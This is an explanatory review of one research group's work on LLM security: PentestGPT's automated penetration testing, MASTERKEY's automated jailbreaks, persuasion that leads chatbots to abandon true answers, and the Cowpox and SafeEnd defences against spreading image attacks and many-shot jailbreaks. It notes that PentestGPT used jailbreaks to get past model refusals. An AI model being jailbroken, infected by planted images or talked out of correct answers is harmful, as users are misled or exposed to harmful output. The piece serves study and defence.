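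Yi Liu was also a doctoral student at NTU, according to the university's announcement of MASTERKEY, which doesn't name his supervisor (NTU Singapore, 2023). Yi Liu and Deng contributed equally to that paper, and Yang Liu led the study. Zhang's role is less clear. He is seventh of ten authors on PentestGPT and next to last on MASTERKEY, but last on a 2026 successor to PentestGPT that doesn't list Yang Liu. Zhang writes that he is happier when his students succeed than when he does, and that they "have indeed accomplished more than I have".

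### PentestGPT

In *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) first measured how well chatbots could run a penetration test without special software. They chose 13 practice machines from two training sites, HackTheBox and VulnHub, and divided the solutions into 182 sub-tasks to give models credit for partial progress. The chatbots couldn't run commands themselves, so human experts typed in what the model suggested and reported the result, with instructions not to correct its mistakes.

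GPT-4 broke into five of the 13 machines and completed 52% of the sub-tasks. Google's Bard broke into two machines and GPT-3.5 into one. The models failed most often because they lost track of what they had already found. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and the output of a single scanning tool may take up much of it. Once a conversation exceeds the limit, the model can no longer read the early findings. The models also concentrated on the latest messages, so they tended to keep working on one part of a machine and neglect the rest. Breaking into one of the machines required combining weaknesses in two services. GPT-4 found the first weakness but never connected it with the second.

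PentestGPT divides the work among three modules, each with its own conversation with the model. The reasoning module keeps the overall plan as a tree of tasks, marks which are finished and chooses the next one. After each update it checks that only the lowest-level tasks have changed, in case the model has rewritten the rest by mistake. The generation module receives a single task in a fresh conversation and turns it into detailed steps, then commands. The parsing module shortens the output of the testing tools so that pages of raw output don't take up space needed for the plan.

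Using GPT-4, PentestGPT broke into eight machines and completed 58.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-4 alone. The paper's headline gain of 228.6% is relative to GPT-3.5, a much weaker model. When the team removed the reasoning module, the system did worse than GPT-4 alone. Without the generation module, it did only slightly better, and removing the parsing module made little difference.

PentestGPT failed on both hard machines. It couldn't interpret images, struggled to write working attack code and wasted time guessing passwords. On ten newer HackTheBox machines, it succeeded in 17 of 50 attempts and solved five machines at least once. It also solved nine of 21 challenges from a hacking competition, which would have placed it 24th of 248 teams. But that competition took place in 2021, so GPT-4's training data may have included published solutions.

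It is also unclear how much PentestGPT relied on its human operator. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) points out that Deng carried out some steps on his own initiative in a public demonstration.

### How far such systems have come

By 2026, better models had made much of PentestGPT's original design unnecessary. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes features such as PentestGPT's summaries as "workarounds for 2023-era model limitations". Newer models can read far more text and know more about security tools. The table gives results on the original 13 machines.

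| System | Model | Machines solved |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone (2023 test) | GPT-4 | 5 |
| PentestGPT (2023 test) | GPT-4 | 8 |
| PentestGPT (2026 test) | GPT-4o | 5 |
| PentestGPT (2026 test) | GPT-5.2 | 8 |
| Model with basic command-line access (2026 test) | GPT-5.2 | 8 |
| PentestGPT v2 (2026 test) | GPT-5.2 | 12 |

GPT-5.2 did no better with the original PentestGPT than with basic command-line access. The 2023 and 2026 tests may not be directly comparable, since the original system solved fewer machines with GPT-4o than it had with the older GPT-4.

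To design the new version, the team studied 200 failed runs by five systems. In 42% of them the agent lacked a tool or used one incorrectly, which better software could fix. In the other 58% it had what it needed but planned badly, for example by persisting with a dead end or forgetting a password it had found. PentestGPT v2 therefore estimates how difficult each line of attack is, based on how many steps probably remain, how strong the evidence is, how full the model's memory is and how often similar attempts have worked. It pursues easy options, gathers more information about difficult ones and drops those that keep failing. It also stores its findings in a database outside the conversation.

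The one machine that v2 couldn't break into used a custom communication protocol with no public documentation. The system stopped after three failed attempts because its difficulty score doesn't distinguish hard problems from unfamiliar ones. The other machines have public solutions, which the models may have seen in training. A live HackTheBox season in 2025 was a better test because its solutions stayed secret until the season ended. An early version of v2 solved 10 of 13 machines and ranked in the top 100 of 8,036 active participants, though it solved neither of the two machines in the hardest category.

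Other groups now use PentestGPT as a baseline. In *APT-Agent*, Li, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reported that their fully automated system succeeded in 84.29% of end-to-end tests, compared with 18.57% for what was probably the original version of PentestGPT.

In February 2026, Deng and his co-authors still thought fully autonomous penetration testing was a long way off. They thought the models of the time could not handle unfamiliar weaknesses, defenders who set traps or operations lasting weeks. But they had tested models from late 2025, and much stronger ones were available by late 2026, so their results are better read as a minimum for what AI systems can now do.

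### Jailbreaks and persuasion

In *MasterKey* (2023), Deng, Liu and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and found that automatically generated jailbreaks worked in 21.58% of attempts, compared with 7.33% for existing ones. They reported the problems to the companies, which have since replaced the models tested.

*The Earth is Flat because...*, by Rongwu Xu, Zhang and seven co-authors, is about persuasion rather than jailbreaks. If persistent argument can change a model's answers, a user who argues confidently for a false claim may lead a chatbot to confirm it.

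Later studies show that this can happen, including with newer models. A difficulty in measuring it is that the model may just be agreeing with the last message. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) therefore put the original question to GPT-4o-mini again, without the persuasive arguments, and counted a change of belief only if the answer had changed. The study combined four types of appeal with seven persuasion strategies, and its examples include several in which the model gave up a correct answer.

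In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 resisted at first but declared that the Earth is flat after the user shifted the conversation from evidence to trust. The paper uses the belief that the Earth is round because a person could not give it up without revising many others, including beliefs about navigation and time zones. Individual conversations like this one show that persuasion can work, but not how often it does.

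### Cowpox

AI agents that work together pass one another messages and images, so an attack on one agent can spread to the rest. *Cowpox* (Yutong Wu, Jie Zhang and colleagues, 2025), with Tianwei Zhang as last author, proposes a defence against one such attack, which other researchers published in 2024. Each agent in the system it studies keeps an album of images and shows a partner whichever one best fits the conversation. The attacker plants a doctored image that agents are unusually likely to choose and that makes them produce harmful text.

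The paper treats the attack like an infectious disease. Let *r* be the share of agents infected, *β* the chance that an infected agent infects its partner, and *γ* the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. The share then changes at the rate

d*r*/d*t* = *βr*(1 − *r*)/2 − *γr*

The first term is halved because only half of the agents send an image in each round. If *β* is less than 2*γ*, the outbreak dies out. Otherwise the infected share settles at 1 − 2*γ*/*β*. For example, if *β* is 0.8 and *γ* is 0.1, three-quarters of the agents would stay infected. A defence therefore has to make infection less likely or recovery more likely.

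Cowpox does both while changing only a few agents. These agents use a language model to check for harmful output. When they find some, they create a "cure", a harmless image that agents are slightly more likely to choose than the doctored image. The cure spreads by the same route as the attack and replaces it. Wu and colleagues prove that the infection eventually disappears if the cure converts infected agents faster than the attack converts cured ones, although the proof assumes that agents never forget a conversation.

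The team simulated 128 agents, four of them running Cowpox. After 50 rounds, the attack had infected 94% to 99% of the agents in undefended systems, but about 3% or fewer in defended ones. However, between 55% and 78% of the agents in the defended systems were infected at the peak, and more than 80% caught the infection at some point. Cowpox is therefore much better at ending an outbreak than at preventing one, and an infected agent could still do something irreversible, such as sending money, before it recovers.

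Running Cowpox on 16 agents instead of four reduced the peak to about 40%. In another test, an attacker who built a new doctored image from the cure caused a second, smaller outbreak. All the experiments used one simulated environment in which every agent ran the same small model. According to the paper, both the attack and the defence would need changes to work elsewhere.

### A defence against long jailbreaks

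In a many-shot jailbreak, the attacker puts a long series of examples of a chatbot answering harmful questions before the real request. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Kejia Chen, Jiawen Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence called SafeEnd, which adds one fixed example of a refusal after the request. It needs no retraining and works on models available only over the internet. Tianwei Zhang is again the paper's last author.

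The idea came from looking inside two small models. As the number of harmful examples rose from one to 16, the models' internal representation of the same request moved steadily away from the region associated with refusal. The team argues that the examples act like a brief round of harmful training, and that the refusal pushes the representation back:

Δ*Z* ≈ Δ*Z*(harmful examples) + Δ*Z*(refusal)

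Here Δ*Z* is the total shift in the representation of the request. This explanation is less convincing than the test results. Models of this kind read text in order, so an example placed after the request can change the model's reply but not its representation of the request. The effect also depended heavily on where the refusal was placed. On Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, one set of many-shot attacks succeeded 63.5% of the time with no defence, 58% with the refusal at the start and 4.2% with it at the end. A simpler explanation may be that the model gives most weight to what it read last.

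The team tested SafeEnd against four kinds of attack, including some that build up gradually over a conversation. The attacks' average success rate fell from 76.7% to 2.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 1.9% on Qwen2.5-7B. On GPT-4o, the many-shot attack failed about 90% of the time even without SafeEnd, but the success rate of one of the gradual attacks fell from 100% to zero. SafeEnd affected ordinary users only slightly. Llama's average score on tests of usefulness went from 33.9 to 33.6, and it refused 9.2% of the harmless requests in one test, up from 9.0%.

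Some of the attack success rates reported without the defense may be too high. For Qwen, the paper gives both 39.5% and 22% for a many-shot attack with 32 examples. The main tests also don't include an attacker who knows about the added refusal and tries to get around it. Evasive attacks of that kind exposed the weakness of detectors like CloudRadar.

### The argument over publishing attacks

The case for publishing attacks is that companies can't fix weaknesses they don't know about. In NTU Singapore's announcement, Deng argued that testing chatbots by hand is slow and may miss problems, and that a system like MASTERKEY could cover many more forms of misuse. According to a report for the Singapore news site TODAY, Yi Liu hoped the government would use the technique to check that commercial chatbots comply with the law (Lau, 2024, *AI vs AI*).

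The argument against this research is that attackers can use it too. In its announcement, the university said that MASTERKEY could keep producing new jailbreaks after companies blocked the old ones, "allowing hackers to beat LLM developers at their own game".

The MASTERKEY team promptly reported its findings to the companies, kept the successful prompts private and held back its full dataset until the companies had dealt with the problems. Withholding this material makes the attack harder to copy, though the paper still describes the general approach.

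PentestGPT's developers were more open and released the code to everyone. They acknowledge the risk of misuse and say they promote ethical guidelines and have built in monitoring. Monitoring is a weak safeguard in open-source software because a user can remove it. The tool also relied on jailbreaks because OpenAI's models refused to give some of the hacking instructions that a legitimate tester needs.

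Private warnings work best when one company can fix the problem for everyone, as with a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers. They are much less useful for an attack like BadEdit, because nobody can repair every downloaded copy of a model. PentestGPT involved no flaw to report, so whether releasing it does more good than harm depends on whether defenders or attackers gain more from it. It received more than 6,200 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in nine months, which shows wide interest but not who was using it.

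*Cowpox* raises a similar but smaller question, because its cure works by spreading through agents whose owners may not have agreed to it. The paper's impact statement says that the method introduces no new threats.

### Zhang's stated views

Zhang's public comments on AI risk are brief. He writes that the security and privacy threats from deep learning "could bring disastrous consequences in critical scenarios", and that the widespread use of generative models has raised "ethical and societal concerns". Both remarks introduce descriptions of his group's research. He doesn't say which scenarios he means or how likely they are. He proposes technical responses, such as safety testing and ways to detect and trace misuse.

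Zhang does not appear to have discussed AI risk more broadly, or how governments should regulate AI, in any public interview, talk or signed statement. In the press coverage of MASTERKEY, NTU Singapore's *AI vs AI* (2024) shows him in a photograph with the other three researchers, but the quotations in the university's announcement and the TODAY article all come from his colleagues. Yi Liu hoped that the government would test commercial chatbots, but Zhang has not said publicly whether he shares that hope.
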